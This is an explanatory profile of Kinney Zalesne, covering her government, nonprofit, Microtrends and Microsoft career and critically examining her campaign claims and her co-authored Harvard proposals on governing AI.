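# Kinney Zalesne: Career and Views on Governing AI

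## Who is Kinney Zalesne, and what did she do in government and education?

E. Kinney Zalesne is an American lawyer and strategist who worked in the Clinton administration, in nonprofits and at Microsoft, and who ran unsuccessfully in 2026 to represent Washington, D.C., in the US House of Representatives. Starting in 2023, she wrote with a research network at Harvard on AI governance, the laws, institutions and practices that direct and limit the development and use of AI. Much of governing a technology is ordinary legislative work, such as deciding which parts of a flawed bill to fight and which to accept, and Zalesne did that kind of work at the Justice Department in the 1990s.

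### From Philadelphia to the White House

Zalesne graduated from Yale College and Harvard Law School, according to the biography on her website, and worked as an assistant district attorney in Philadelphia. Other biographical summaries list an earlier clerkship with federal judge J. William Ditter Jr., from 1991 to 1993. Neither her website nor her campaign's site, Kinney for DC, mentions the clerkship.

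In 1995 Zalesne moved to Washington as a White House Fellow in the office of Vice President Al Gore. Fellows spend a year early in their careers as paid assistants to cabinet-level officials, the president's staff or the vice president's office, according to a White House announcement, *Appointment for Members of the President's Commission on White House Fellowships* (The American Presidency Project, 1993). Their duties typically include writing speeches and helping to review and draft legislation, according to a notice to applicants, *Rahall Announces White House Fellowships Available* (Office of Rep. Nick Rahall, 1993). They do not run programs themselves. Fellows come from many occupations, and the eighteen announced for the class after Zalesne's included a New York fire lieutenant and a newspaper reporter (White House, 1996).

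In a questionnaire for her 2026 campaign, published verbatim as WTOP's *Get to know DC delegate candidate Kinney Zalesne* (2026), Zalesne wrote that at the White House she had fought to make sure every school and library in D.C. was wired for the internet, especially in Wards 7 and 8. This is her own account, and it describes her effort more than its results. As a fellow in Gore's office, she could well have drafted speeches or reviewed legislation on school connections, but that would not show how much of the wiring resulted from her work. Papers from Gore's office with her name on them would establish her part, and installation dates for D.C. schools would show how much of the wiring was done during the fellowship or soon after it.

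### Juvenile justice under Janet Reno

The fellowship ended in 1996. According to her biography, Zalesne was a strategist on that year's Clinton-Gore re-election campaign. By June 1997 she was at the Justice Department, on the staff of Attorney General Janet Reno. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Government Manual* (1998) lists her as one of six Assistants to the Attorney General in June 1998. A year later, the Congressional Directory's *Department of Justice* (1999) pages list her as one of five lawyers with the title Counsel to the Attorney General.

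The attorney general heads the Justice Department and is the federal government's chief law enforcement officer. Counsels are lawyers in the attorney general's own office. They follow and advise on particular subjects and deal with other parts of government on the attorney general's behalf, but they don't manage a division. Zalesne's subject, at least in 1997 and 1998, was juvenile crime, and her faxes and memos to the White House show the job in unusual detail.

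The law at issue was the Juvenile Justice Act, through which the department funded state and local programs to prevent and treat delinquency. Congress had last renewed it in 1992, and bills to renew it again had failed in the previous Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Juvenile Justice Act Reauthorization*. In February 1997 the administration sent Congress a bill on gangs and youth violence. Senate Republicans were working on a different bill, S. 10, under Judiciary Committee chairman Orrin Hatch.

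Zalesne's faxes from that summer are in a Clinton Library folder, the Domestic Policy Council's *Crime* (1997). In June she sent a White House aide a list of the department's objections to Hatch's latest draft, which were that it had no dedicated money for crime prevention, too little for prosecutors and courts, and no major gun provisions. She also sent a plan for amendments, including $100 million for after-school programs, and noted which ones still needed a sponsor. On July 15 Zalesne reported that the House had voted 413 to 14 to pass a bill the administration supported. She also recorded the department's view of each of that day's committee votes in the Senate. The department was sorry to lose a requirement that dealers supply a child safety lock with every handgun, but it opposed a proposal that no juvenile could waive the right to a lawyer without first consulting one. In the department's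 view, the broad version would have stopped police from questioning young people on the street.

In August, Zalesne and Kent Markus, Reno's deputy chief of staff, sent the White House a strategy for the coming year's spending bill. The House committee had approved $100 million for prevention and the Senate committee $75 million. Markus and Zalesne wanted the House amount without the House's block-grant structure, so that the department could choose which projects to fund. They also wanted $100 million for prosecutors and courts, taken from a $300 million enforcement grant. They listed the minimum the administration should accept for each purpose, totaling $475 million, and advised seriously considering a veto if funding for prevention, for prosecutors and courts, or for the department's juvenile justice office fell below its minimum.

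Markus and Zalesne wrote a memo on January 28, 1998, now in the Domestic Policy Council's *Crime* (1998) folder, to prepare two White House officials, Rahm Emanuel and Elena Kagan, for a meeting that the Children's Defense Fund had requested. The Fund, the NAACP, the ACLU and other groups disliked S. 10 so much that many of them wanted to stop any juvenile justice bill that year. Markus and Zalesne agreed with most of the groups' objections but disagreed about tactics. They expected Congress to pass something in an election year, and thought that if the groups tried to block the bill and failed, it would reach the president in a worse form than if they had worked to improve it. The administration also wanted parts of S. 10, including more discretion for federal prosecutors and new tools against gangs.

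The memo then lists six points of dispute, with suggested replies. On trying juveniles as adults, the groups cited studies in which young people tried in adult courts reoffended more often. Markus and Zalesne replied that the studies showed correlation, not causation, because prosecutors may send the juveniles most likely to reoffend to adult court. They added that only about 200 juveniles a year came before federal courts. They sided firmly with the groups on separating young detainees from adults. Existing law required separation by sight and sound, while S. 10 would have barred only contact that gave an adult the chance to harm or threaten a juvenile.

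Their forecast that S. 10 was likely to pass came into doubt. In September 1998 a *Los Angeles Times* editorial, which White House staff kept in the same folder, complained that support for a compromise was eroding after House Republicans had merged the popular House bill with a much harsher one. The argument for amending S. 10 depended on the forecast, because if the bill was likely to fail, the groups lost little by opposing it outright.

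Another statement in the WTOP questionnaire is that as Reno's counsel, Zalesne helped defeat Republican efforts to kill after-school programs, which then helped drive down crime in D.C. These papers confirm that she worked on after-school and prevention money, though in 1997 the fight was mostly to get new funds into bills that lacked them. It is harder to credit the programs with the drop in crime. Justice Department officials themselves told Hatch in 1997 that juvenile violent crime had already fallen substantially across the country in 1994 and 1995, so any effect of the programs on later declines has to be separated from a trend that began before them.

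### College Summit and Hillel

Zalesne left the Justice Department for College Summit, a nonprofit now called PeerForward that helps students from low-income families get to college. J.B. Schramm had started it in 1995 in the basement of an affordable-housing provider in Adams Morgan, a Washington neighborhood. He believed that the city's poorer students had far more talent than colleges knew how to spot, so the program focused on the step between school and college. It began with workshops for students and later operated through partnerships with high schools, helping them build what its supporters call a college-going culture, in which students and staff expect graduates to go on to college. According to Zalesne's campaign site, the aim was for every student who could succeed in college to get there.

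Zalesne was deputy director of College Summit and became its president in 2000. The fullest description of her work there is Schramm's *Letter of Testimony for Kinney Zalesne*, an endorsement published by her 2026 campaign. Schramm recalled recruiting her while she was working for Reno on community-based crime prevention, and wrote that she left the Justice Department within months of attending one workshop. The department still listed her in June 1999, so College Summit was about four years old when she arrived. It was then a neighborhood program serving a few hundred students. By Schramm's account, it grew into a regional and then a national program over the next four years, and its budget increased twentyfold.

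Schramm was in a position to know, but he was also a friend writing on behalf of a candidate, and he gave no dollar figures. A twentyfold increase would be less money for a program run from a basement than for an established charity. The letter does support the view that Zalesne's contribution was to expand the program by raising money, finding partners and taking a local method to other places.

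Zalesne next served as executive vice president for the United States at Hillel, the Jewish campus organization, in 2004 and 2005. She later wrote an article that treated student engagement there as a form of social entrepreneurship, the use of business-like methods for a social purpose.

Zalesne and Schramm continued to write together after she left College Summit, producing policy papers and a 2009 *New York Times* op-ed, "High School's Last Test". Schramm described the change in federal law that College Summit championed, which was to judge high schools on how many of their students enroll in college and stay there, as well as on how many graduate. A school measured only by its graduation rate can be considered successful even if few of its graduates continue their education. But enrollment and persistence also depend on family income, tuition and the colleges themselves, none of which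 a high school controls.

### Enrollment and the Nobel money

In the WTOP questionnaire, Zalesne wrote that as president of PeerForward she helped raise D.C.'s college enrollment rate from under 40 percent to over 60 percent. She did not give years for the two figures or specify whose enrollment they measure. The rate can be far higher among students who finish high school than among everyone who starts it, and it will be lower when measured the autumn after graduation than several years later.

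The size of the claimed rise is also a reason for caution. A program that began the period with a few hundred students could change results at the schools it served long before it moved the average for a whole city. Schramm, writing in support of Zalesne, said only that College Summit boosted enrollment and persistence among low-income students. Testing the claim would require the D.C. rate, measured the same way at the start and end of Zalesne's tenure, and a comparison between schools that took part and schools that did not. Zalesne and Schramm had wanted the law to hold high schools accountable for this kind of result. Without those numbers, the rise of more than twenty points rests on a campaign statement, and the word "helped" leaves open how much of it Zalesne or College Summit brought about.

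Zalesne added that this work "earned PeerForward a portion of Barack Obama's Nobel Peace Prize money". Obama divided the $1.4 million award among ten charities, giving $125,000 each to College Summit and five other education groups, according to the White House's *The President Donates Nobel Prize Money to Charity*.

The gift was announced on March 11, 2010, roughly six years after Zalesne had left College Summit (MPR News, *Obama gives away $1.4M Nobel prize*, 2010). The White House described College Summit as a national organization that worked with high schools to increase enrollment, and did not mention D.C.'s enrollment rate. Ashoka, a social-entrepreneurship network that counts Schramm among its fellows, presented the gift as an honor for Schramm and College Summit in *US Fellows honored by Obama; featured in the NY Times*. Zalesne can fairly say that she helped build the national organization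 Obama chose to support. But the claim that her work on D.C. enrollment earned the money goes beyond the White House's stated reasons and leaves out the people who ran College Summit in the six years after she left.

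## What did Zalesne contribute to Microtrends and to Microsoft's strategy?

After Hillel, Zalesne worked with Mark Penn, a pollster who advised both Clintons. They wrote a bestselling book, *Microtrends*, and then a newspaper column. In 2013 Zalesne joined Microsoft, where she spent most of the next nine years on corporate strategy. Reviewers and bloggers closely examined her writing with Penn, but very little is public about her work at Microsoft.

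### Three Clinton campaigns

Biographical summaries list Zalesne as a consultant to Penn's polling firm, Penn, Schoen and Berland. Her own website does not mention the firm, and neither does the publisher's short author note in HBG Library's *Mark Penn*, which covers only her government and nonprofit jobs. It is unclear when she worked for the firm, what she did or who her clients were.

Zalesne's website lists her as a senior strategist on three campaigns: the 1996 Clinton-Gore re-election, Hillary Clinton's 2006 Senate re-election and Hillary Clinton's 2008 presidential campaign. Penn was a key adviser to the first and chief strategist for the other two, according to a Milken Institute biography. This overlap is consistent with Zalesne having worked through Penn's firm, at least in 2006 and 2008, but none of these biographies mentions this. Washingtonian's *A DNC Official Will Run for Eleanor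 Holmes Norton’s Seat* (2025) lists the 1996 and 2008 campaigns but not the Senate race.

Zalesne's 1996 campaign job must have been short, since it fell between her White House fellowship and her move to the Justice Department. *Former GDS Parent Announces Run for Congress* (2026), an article in the high school newspaper The Augur Bit, dates the job to 1996–97, but any work in 1997 came after the November 1996 election.

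### The one percent idea

In *Microtrends*, Penn and Zalesne (2007) argued that one percent of Americans, about three million people, is enough to launch a business or a social movement. They called a small, growing group of this kind a microtrend. In a talk at Microsoft Research, also titled *Microtrends*, Penn reasoned that people used to unite mainly by geography or race, but the internet lets them find others who share a particular interest. If three million of them care enough, they can make a product succeed or decide a close election.

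In a Washington Monthly review, Ed Kilgore counted 75 groups profiled in the book, 64 American and 11 from other countries. Zalesne's website gives the number as more than 80. The short chapters follow a pattern that The New York Sun's *Going Trendspotting* unkindly described as a recipe: a supposedly surprising fact, some numbers, and then ideas for selling things to the group.

Penn and Zalesne did not stick to their one percent threshold. The journalist Ezra Klein noted in *Trending Toward Inanity* that they also wrote about left-handers, who are roughly 10 percent of the population, and about what would happen if a tenth of one percent turned to al Qaeda. The threshold works best as a rule of thumb for business, since three million customers would be plenty for most companies. In a national election, that many voters matter only if the race is close or they live in the right places.

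Kilgore questioned the larger claim that small trends had replaced big ones. He pointed out that many of the book's groups came from one very big trend, the movement of women into paid work. If he was right, a company that studied the groups one at a time could miss their shared cause, which would make it harder to guess which group might grow next.

### Are rich voters more impressionable?

A chapter of Microtrends, "Impressionable Elites", got attention in political circles. The chapter cites a poll in which Penn's firm asked voters whether issues, character or experience mattered most to them in choosing a candidate. A writer at HuffPost reproduced the results.

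| Voters | Issues | Character | Issues minus character |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 32% | +16 |
| Income under $100,000 | 51% | 30% | +21 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 37% | 45% | −8 |

Penn and Zalesne called this a 29-point swing, from +21 to −8. The share of voters choosing issues differed by 14 points. Penn and Zalesne concluded that the well-off people who dominate political discussion used to make it more substantive and now make it less so.

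The poll probably shows that richer voters answered differently. Penn and Zalesne later cited the firm's poll of 806 likely voters, and the HuffPost writer thought it was probably the one in the book. About a quarter of voters reported incomes over $100,000, which would be roughly 200 people in that poll. With a random sample of 200, character's eight-point lead over issues could be chance, because its margin of error is about 12 points. The 29-point difference between the income groups is too big to dismiss as chance. But the poll also included extra Democratic primary voters, which makes the real margins of error wider.

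Calling these voters "impressionable" is a much bigger step. Someone who votes on character may be judging whether a candidate is honest, which is a serious reason to choose a president. Kilgore added that one answer to the question was obviously the respectable one, and that richer people might just have been more willing to admit to the other.

The apparent effect of income could also have reflected political differences. The HuffPost writer found that answers to a similar question in a September 2008 *Los Angeles Times*/Bloomberg poll varied by party and ideology. Issues were a more common choice among Democrats and liberals. Republicans and conservatives leaned more toward experience, and slightly more toward character. Penn and Zalesne did not present an analysis that separated the effects of income and party. A HuffPost reader who checked the American National Election Studies, a long-running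 academic survey, reported no link between high income or education and a preference for character.

Penn and Zalesne later stretched the finding further. After Bernard Madoff was exposed for defrauding many wealthy investors, they wrote in their column that gut feeling swayed the top 1 percent more than facts did. They cited the poll of 806 people, which the HuffPost writer estimated could hardly have included more than 15 people from the top 1 percent.

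### How reviewers received the book

Many reviewers enjoyed *Microtrends*. Zalesne's page about the book quotes *The New York Times* calling it "unrelentingly fascinating" and *The Economist* recommending its "dozens of social insights that could well be turned to profit". These promotional excerpts praise the book for being interesting and commercially useful more than for its handling of evidence. A *Library Journal* review quoted by the bookseller Powell's found Penn at his best when arguing from numbers and less convincing when he relied on anecdotes and popular culture.

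Klein thought the numbers were the worst part. In one chapter, *Microtrends* predicted that a rise in left-handedness would bring more military innovation and more great artists, based on a list of famous left-handers. But the same chapter attributed the rise to parents no longer training their children to use the right hand. In that case, the country had no more natural left-handers than before, and there was no obvious reason to expect more military innovation or great artists.

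Klein also attacked a chapter on young people who wanted to be snipers, which was based on a poll of 601 young Californians. About 1 percent of them said they expected to be snipers in ten years. Klein mistakenly objected that this result was smaller than the poll's four-point margin of error. That margin applies to answers near 50 percent; for an answer near 1 percent in a sample that size, it is under one point. He was right, though, that Penn and Zalesne read a new patriotism and a wish to master difficult mathematics into the answers of about six people, whom nobody had interviewed further.

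A microtrend has to be growing, and the New York Sun's reviewer criticized the chapter on "Snowed-Under Slobs" for relying on a single 2007 poll, which could not show growth. In that poll, one person in 20 admitted to being very messy or to related problems. Another chapter had long-term data on personal bankruptcies, which rose about 350 percent between 1980 and 2005. Penn and Zalesne projected nearly 8 million a year by 2025 if the rise continued. They did not discuss the October 2005 overhaul of bankruptcy law, after which filings fell in 2006 to their lowest level since 1988.

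Kilgore was more forgiving. He read *Microtrends* as a business book, and thought a company could make good money from products for left-handers whether or not they were unusually creative. He also noted that much of the material came from census data and business reports. The chapter on second homes, for example, showed that owning one had become increasingly middle-class. On this reading, chapters based on counts of what people do are more reliable than those based on a single poll question.

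### Who wrote what

The publisher credits the book to Mark Penn "with" E. Kinney Zalesne. Kilgore and *The New York Times*, in *Why There’s Strength in Small Numbers* (2007), called her Penn's co-author. Zalesne's biography says she "collaborated" with Penn, while her 2026 campaign site, Kinney for DC, calls her a "Bestselling Co-Author".

None of these descriptions shows who did what. The book is written in Penn's voice, with phrases such as "a standard poll question I ask in campaigns", and some of the data came from his firm. But Penn was running Burson-Marsteller, a very large public relations company, and was also Hillary Clinton's chief strategist, so it seems likely that Zalesne did a good deal of the research and drafting. If so, she deserves a good share of the credit for the book's readability and bears some responsibility for its weaker numbers.

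Most critics wrote as though Penn were the only author. Kilgore thought *Microtrends* would probably have been "a quiet best-seller with a cult following" if it had come out under Zalesne's name. Because it carried Penn's name, people searched it for clues to the Clinton campaign.

### The column and Zalesne LLC

Penn and Zalesne also wrote a "Microtrends" column for *The Wall Street Journal*. The book was published in September 2007, and according to her biography, the column ran for a year after publication. That wording seems loose, since the HuffPost writer described the column as new when discussing the piece on Madoff, who was arrested in December 2008.

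The best-known installment, *America's Newest Profession* (Penn and Zalesne, 2009), reported that 452,000 Americans made a living from blogging, almost as many as from practicing law. That same day, a writer for the literary magazine VQR traced the figure to an estimate of more than 20 million American bloggers, multiplied by a finding that blogging was the main source of income for 2 percent of bloggers. The 2 percent came from an email survey of 1,290 bloggers in 66 countries. People who earned their living from blogs were probably more likely than others to answer it, and many respondents were not American.

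Penn and Zalesne also wrote that 1.7 million people, close to 1 percent of American adults, were blogging for at least some income, which would make them a microtrend by the book's own test. According to the VQR writer, the source for that figure had counted people who gave making money as one of their reasons for blogging, whether or not they made any. The writer guessed that no more than 10,000 Americans made a living from their blogs, though no survey supported that figure either. CJR's *No Power of the Penn* (2009) mocked the column on the same day and called its numbers fuzzy.

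Penn (2009) replied at once and alone in *Mark Penn posts follow-up to his Wall Street Journal Microtrends Column*. He said that studies of blogging were scarce, that he and Zalesne had used the best they could find, and that they had given a source for every number. He defended the multiplication and the claim that a blog with 100,000 monthly visitors could earn $75,000 a year, though he conceded that this was an average and not a median. The median was $22,000. Citing sources let readers check the work, but Penn did not address the main problem, which was whether the people in the survey resembled American bloggers in general.

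Around 2009 Zalesne started Zalesne LLC, a consulting firm. Her biography describes its specialty as "CEO positioning", which generally means helping chief executives decide what to be known for and how to present themselves. It says her clients included the heads of Fortune 50 companies, mid-sized companies and technology start-ups, but doesn't name them. She ran the firm for four years, according to The Augur Bit.

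### Microsoft

Zalesne joined Microsoft in 2013. Penn had joined in 2012, and he became chief strategy officer in 2014 and left in 2015. They had worked together before, but no published account of her hiring says that he recruited her. Penn had ties to Microsoft before either of them worked there, as the publisher's note for *Microtrends* listed Bill Gates among the people he advised.

Biographical summaries say Zalesne was promoted to general manager in 2015. Her campaign site and Washington Jewish Week's *Appreciating Jewish Life With Kinney Zalesne* both give her title as general manager of corporate strategy. The *Technology & Democracy* page of Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation lists her as "Former Co-Head of Corporate Strategy." The two titles are compatible, because Zalesne's own biography gives her job title as general manager and says she spent most of her time at Microsoft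 "co-leading" the strategy team.

"Co-head" could still suggest a higher rank than Zalesne held. In April 2015, Microsoft named Kurt DelBene, a former president of its Office division, executive vice president of Corporate Strategy and Planning, reporting to chief executive Satya Nadella (Microsoft, 2015). DelBene kept the top strategy job until 2021, when the company divided his duties among several executives, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's head of corporate strategy is leaving the company in June*. So for most of her time as a general manager, Zalesne helped lead a team in an area that DelBene ran.

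From 2020, according to the same summaries, Zalesne worked on "Responsible Growth Strategy". The phrase could cover privacy, competition law, the environment, AI or all of these. Her published biographies don't explain it or mention any decision she shaped, product she worked on or policy she wrote. Strategy teams mostly advise executives in private, so this lack of detail is normal for such a job, but it leaves her influence at Microsoft unknown.

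Zalesne published her proposals on AI governance in 2023 and later, after she had left Microsoft. Her biography links to them in its paragraph about Microsoft, which could give the impression that they came out of her job there. In the Washington Jewish Week interview, also from after her departure, she said that law used to set the rules of society and that technology companies were increasingly doing so. Her years at Microsoft may well have helped form that view, though she did not mention the company when she made the point.

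Her departure date is also uncertain. "Almost nine years" from some point in 2013 would end between late 2021 and late 2022. The Augur Bit reports that she returned to politics in 2022 as a deputy national finance chair of the Democratic National Committee. This fits that range but does not settle the date, because she was already politically active while at Microsoft. In 2020 she wrote an appeal to working women to support Joe Biden, and in 2021 she founded a network of women executives who contribute to Democratic candidates, according to Washingtonian.

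## What did Zalesne argue about technology and AI at Harvard?

Zalesne had left Microsoft by April 2023, when she published a short paper on how to judge new technologies. Nine months later, she and five co-authors published a much longer one on governing AI. Both papers came out of a Harvard research network that the political philosopher Danielle Allen leads, and both are based on Allen's political theory, so it takes some care to work out which parts are Zalesne's.

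### The Allen Lab and Zalesne's title

Allen directs the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, a research group at Harvard Kennedy School's Ash Center that looks for ways to make democratic institutions more responsive and inclusive. Its work on technology centers on a network called Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance (GETTING-Plurality). According to the lab, the network links philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, lawyers and technologists, and tries to get academic ideas into policy and industry practice.

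Zalesne's website lists her as a senior advisor there, while Harvard's membership list and the 2024 paper describe her as a member. The two titles are compatible, since MINT's *GETTING-Plurality Research Network*, a page from a philosophy lab with ties to the network, describes a group of "senior advisors, fellows, and researchers". Neither Harvard source calls Zalesne a fellow, though the membership list gives that title to others, including her coauthor Shlomit Wagman. Zalesne also served on the board of the Collective Intelligence Project, a partner organization that two former network members co-founded.

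### The 2023 brief

Zalesne wrote the first paper with Nick Pyati, a technology strategist who, like her, had worked at the Justice Department. In the three-page brief *Putting Flourishing First*, Zalesne and Pyati (2023) explained and commented on a longer white paper by Allen and five colleagues, "The Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies". The GETTING-Plurality Research Network described that white paper as foundational to its work. The white paper is about online services that no single company controls, such as the fediverse, a set of social media servers run by different people that can exchange posts. The brief does not mention AI.

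Zalesne and Pyati broke the white paper's argument into four steps. The first is that the purpose of technology is to advance human flourishing, a term they did not define. They wrote that design teams ask how customers will use a product, whether it beats the competition and how much money it will make, but rarely whether it helps people flourish. They thought a society had to declare what technology was for before it could steer technology.

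The second step is that people cannot flourish without autonomy. Autonomy includes negative liberties, which protect a person's body, property, conscience and speech from interference, and positive liberties, which let people run their own lives and share in governing their communities. Some products offer convenience and distraction but leave people unable to understand what is happening to them or to make a real choice. Zalesne and Pyati compared this trade-off to the bargain autocrats offer their citizens, "prosperity at the price of freedom".

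Third, autonomy depends on democratic values. Allen and her colleagues had named five: difference without domination, self-determination, egalitarian pluralism, the capacity to connect and coordinate, and collective ownership of the assets that shared government needs. These are the core values of power-sharing liberalism, Allen's theory that a just society protects people's right to take part in governing as firmly as it protects their private freedoms. According to Allen's Harvard page, *Danielle Allen*, her 2023 book *Justice by Means of Democracy* is the theoretical foundation of her current work.

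The last step turns the political values into tests for technology. For instance, self-determination becomes user control, and egalitarian pluralism, the idea that different groups should live together as equals, becomes decentralization. Zalesne and Pyati called this translation an "adapter kit". They wrote that it would "surely not" work precisely and predictably, but they expected each test case to improve it.

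In one of Zalesne and Pyati's examples, a decentralized network can be a counterweight to governments and big platforms, but it can also splinter its users and leave them easier to exploit. A network that splintered its users this way would pass the test of decentralization while doing little for their autonomy, and Zalesne and Pyati offered no rule for deciding which matters more. The kit looks more useful for raising questions during design than for approving or rejecting a finished product.

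In the brief, Zalesne and Pyati put much of the responsibility on users and proposed no law or regulator. They thought users should take their role as seriously as citizens take theirs. If users didn't, they warned, others would choose technology's values for them.

### From the brief to the Roadmap

Allen, Sarah Hubbard, Woojin Lim, Allison Stanger, Wagman and Zalesne wrote *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), which gave most of the work to government instead. They objected that existing approaches to AI governance were mostly reactive and punitive. They considered protecting individual rights necessary, but thought it gave a society little guidance about what it wanted from the technology. Their alternative starts from four propositions, three of which closely follow the brief.

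| Step | 2023 brief | 2024 Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The purpose of technology is to advance human flourishing | Technology ought to advance human flourishing |
| 2 | Flourishing requires autonomy | Flourishing requires individual autonomy |
| 3 | Autonomy requires democratic values | Autonomy requires democratic values |
| 4 | Democratic values can serve as tests for new technologies | Autonomy requires the material bases of empowerment |

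The change to the first step is an improvement. People have built technology for many purposes, including war and surveillance, so it is easier to defend a claim about what technology should do than one about what its purpose is.

In the fourth proposition, which is new, Allen and colleagues argued that people need a productive place in the economy because it gives them influence over their own lives as well as income. They therefore wanted AI that expands what people can do without replacing them at work, and more power-sharing between workers and owners. They cited earlier work by Allen and others for this, not the brief. They kept the five democratic values under the third proposition but dropped the "adapter kit".

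Zalesne's contribution is clearest in the wording. The design teams at the whiteboard, the companies' grand mission statements, the comparison with autocrats and the line that society must "say out loud that we prefer to flourish" all reappear almost word for word. Allen and colleagues disclosed that they had reused material from the brief. They thanked Pyati, who had helped write these passages, in the acknowledgments, but he is not an author of the paper. Many of the ideas in the passages came from the white paper, which Zalesne did not write.

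The only other indication of who contributed what is a statement that all the authors "contributed evenly". Zalesne put her name to the whole paper, but nothing in it ties her to a particular policy proposal. The version published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, *A roadmap for governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), added a seventh author, Omoaholo Omoakhalen. Its abstract gives power-sharing liberalism more prominence and gives the number of recommendations as 17, one more than the preprint lists.

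### Six tasks for government

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, banning some and placing requirements on others. Allen and colleagues thought this was a good start but too narrow, partly because it overlooked risks that arise when AI interacts with other social systems. They gave the example of AI that helps courts decide who gets bail. If a developer trains it on racially biased records, it may repeat the bias, which they called a capabilities risk. If judges come to rely on it to make their decisions, the public may lose faith in the courts. They called this an interaction risk, which better training data would not remove.

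They then set out six tasks for any government that wants to govern AI well:

1. Block or reduce the harm from making AI as well as from using it, including poor labor conditions and damage to the climate.
2. Detect new capabilities as they emerge, and keep them under human control.
3. Stop criminals and other bad actors from using AI for fraud, cyberattacks or fake videos.
4. Steer AI toward public goods, with public money for research in areas such as education and drug development.
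5. Bring more technical experts into government, and include people with training in ethics on every agency's AI staff. Colleges with many science and engineering graduates would expect them to do national service at some point.
6. Strengthen democracy itself, through civic education, online tools for public participation, and changes to voting.

The sixth task concerns elections, which is unusual for a paper on AI. Allen and colleagues reasoned that moving power from companies to public agencies helps only if the public controls those agencies. They recommended nonpartisan primaries and either ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, or approval voting, in which they can support more than one. A candidate who needs support from a rival's voters has less reason to attack the rival, which might reduce demand for toxic AI-generated campaign material. Their recommendation is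 firmer than their discussion of it, where they say only that such reforms might help and that political scientists should keep studying them.

### A regulator, licenses and a global accord

The plan's main new institution is an AI regulator that would coordinate existing agencies. Those agencies would keep enforcing the laws they already know, such as consumer protection and anti-discrimination law, but with new staff who understood AI. Allen and colleagues called for a free-standing regulator in one passage and gave the role to the Commerce Department in another. Commerce could start sooner, but its job of promoting American business could conflict with regulating it.

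The regulator would license labs whose research it expected to produce models with new capabilities. A licensed lab would have to meet security standards, test its models during training and before and after release, and satisfy set criteria before releasing a model with new capabilities. Makers of low-risk tools could instead seek a certificate from an industry-supported board, and the regulator would audit the results.

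A common objection to licensing is that it favors large companies, which can afford lawyers and testing more easily than start-ups can. That would conflict with Zalesne and her co-authors' aim of reducing the power of a few technology executives and investors. They partly addressed this by proposing lighter treatment for low-risk tools and calling for anti-monopoly enforcement. Requiring a license for emergent capabilities is also difficult because developers often don't foresee them, so a lab may not know in advance that it needs a license. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used computing power to decide which companies had to report to the government. That is easier to check, but it can miss a capable model trained with less computing power.

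Allen and colleagues also wanted the Energy Department to invest in public computing power, separate from the private sector's, which would let the government run its own tests of AI models. If the government had to borrow a company's computers or accept its test results, it would be in a weak position to challenge the company.

They proposed an accord for the rest of the world, under which countries would commit not to be the first to use generative AI models against civilians or digital infrastructure, and to allow "no unregulated release to open source". Releasing a model to open source means publishing it so that anyone can use and modify it. They suggested modeling an international body on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programs, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global policy on money laundering.

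The open-source commitment is in tension with the 2023 brief, in which decentralization was a sign that a technology respected pluralism. Publishing a model spreads control of it widely, but nobody can then recall the copies or make everyone who has one keep its safeguards. Allen and colleagues noted the opposing view, from a joint statement that Mozilla released, that openness makes AI safer. The commitment's effect depends largely on the meaning of "unregulated", which they did not define. Many supporters of open models might accept a safety test before publication, but they would not accept a license that only large companies could get.

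There seems to be little published discussion of the paper. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites it. Allen presented it at a workshop where Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who works on the ethics of technology, was the commentator. GETTING-Plurality's video of the session, *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, comes without a written summary of Reich's comments.

### Present harms or existential risk?

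Researchers were debating at the time whether governments should focus on harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and privacy violations, or on the chance that future systems could threaten human survival. Allen and colleagues called this a "false dichotomy". They saw the problem as organizational rather than philosophical, and argued that a government could address both by having existing agencies handle present harms while a new agency or task force watched for dangerous capabilities.

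But a government that gives each problem its own office still has to divide money, skilled staff and legislators' time among those offices. If Congress had $100 million for one more program, it might have to choose between enforcing discrimination law and testing models for catastrophic risks. The right choice depends partly on the factual question of how likely a catastrophe is, and partly on the philosophical question of how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against a smaller harm that is certain. Allen and colleagues leaned toward one answer when they described the feared catastrophes as far-off and unlikely, and said that people who predicted them had taken cues from science fiction.

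In their favor, much of the work does serve both purposes. Government experts who can test a model for bias can also learn to test it for dangerous capabilities, and outside audits help with both. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) had already proposed that the two camps reach an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. That claim is more modest than the Roadmap's, and more convincing because the paper acknowledges that the deeper disagreement is real.

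The disagreement returns whenever the two goals conflict. Publishing a model, for example, lets outsiders check it for bias but also makes it available to someone planning an attack. Allen and colleagues could assign each concern to a different agency, but someone would still have to decide which agency should prevail.

### Microsoft's funding

Microsoft helped fund the network, along with the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation, the accounting firm EY and the Ash Center, as Allen and colleagues disclosed. But their note on Zalesne describes her only as a member of the network and omits her recent job as a general manager at Microsoft, which the 2023 brief had mentioned. Some of the network's members also worked at Microsoft. The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation lists Pyati in strategy at the company and Glen Weyl, a coauthor of the white paper, at Microsoft Research.

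The proposals don't clearly favor Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Licensing could help the company by making it harder for new rivals to enter the market, but anti-monopoly enforcement and public computing power could hurt it. There is no evidence that Microsoft influenced the paper, though a fuller note on Zalesne would have made this easier for readers to judge.

### After the executive order

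The network advised the White House before the Roadmap came out. GETTING-Plurality Research Network's *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* presents three memos from 2023, on democracy, national security and economic growth. The national security memo proposed hazard tiers for different kinds of AI and ways to organize regulation. Allen and colleagues reused parts of the memos, but the network's summary does not list who wrote the memos.

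Much of the Roadmap's plan for the United States built on Biden's executive order. Allen and colleagues criticized the order for overlooking risks to democracy, but relied on it for company reporting to the Commerce Department, model testing at the Energy Department and councils to coordinate the agencies. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A president can cancel an executive order, so the Roadmap's system would have been more secure if Congress had written it into law.

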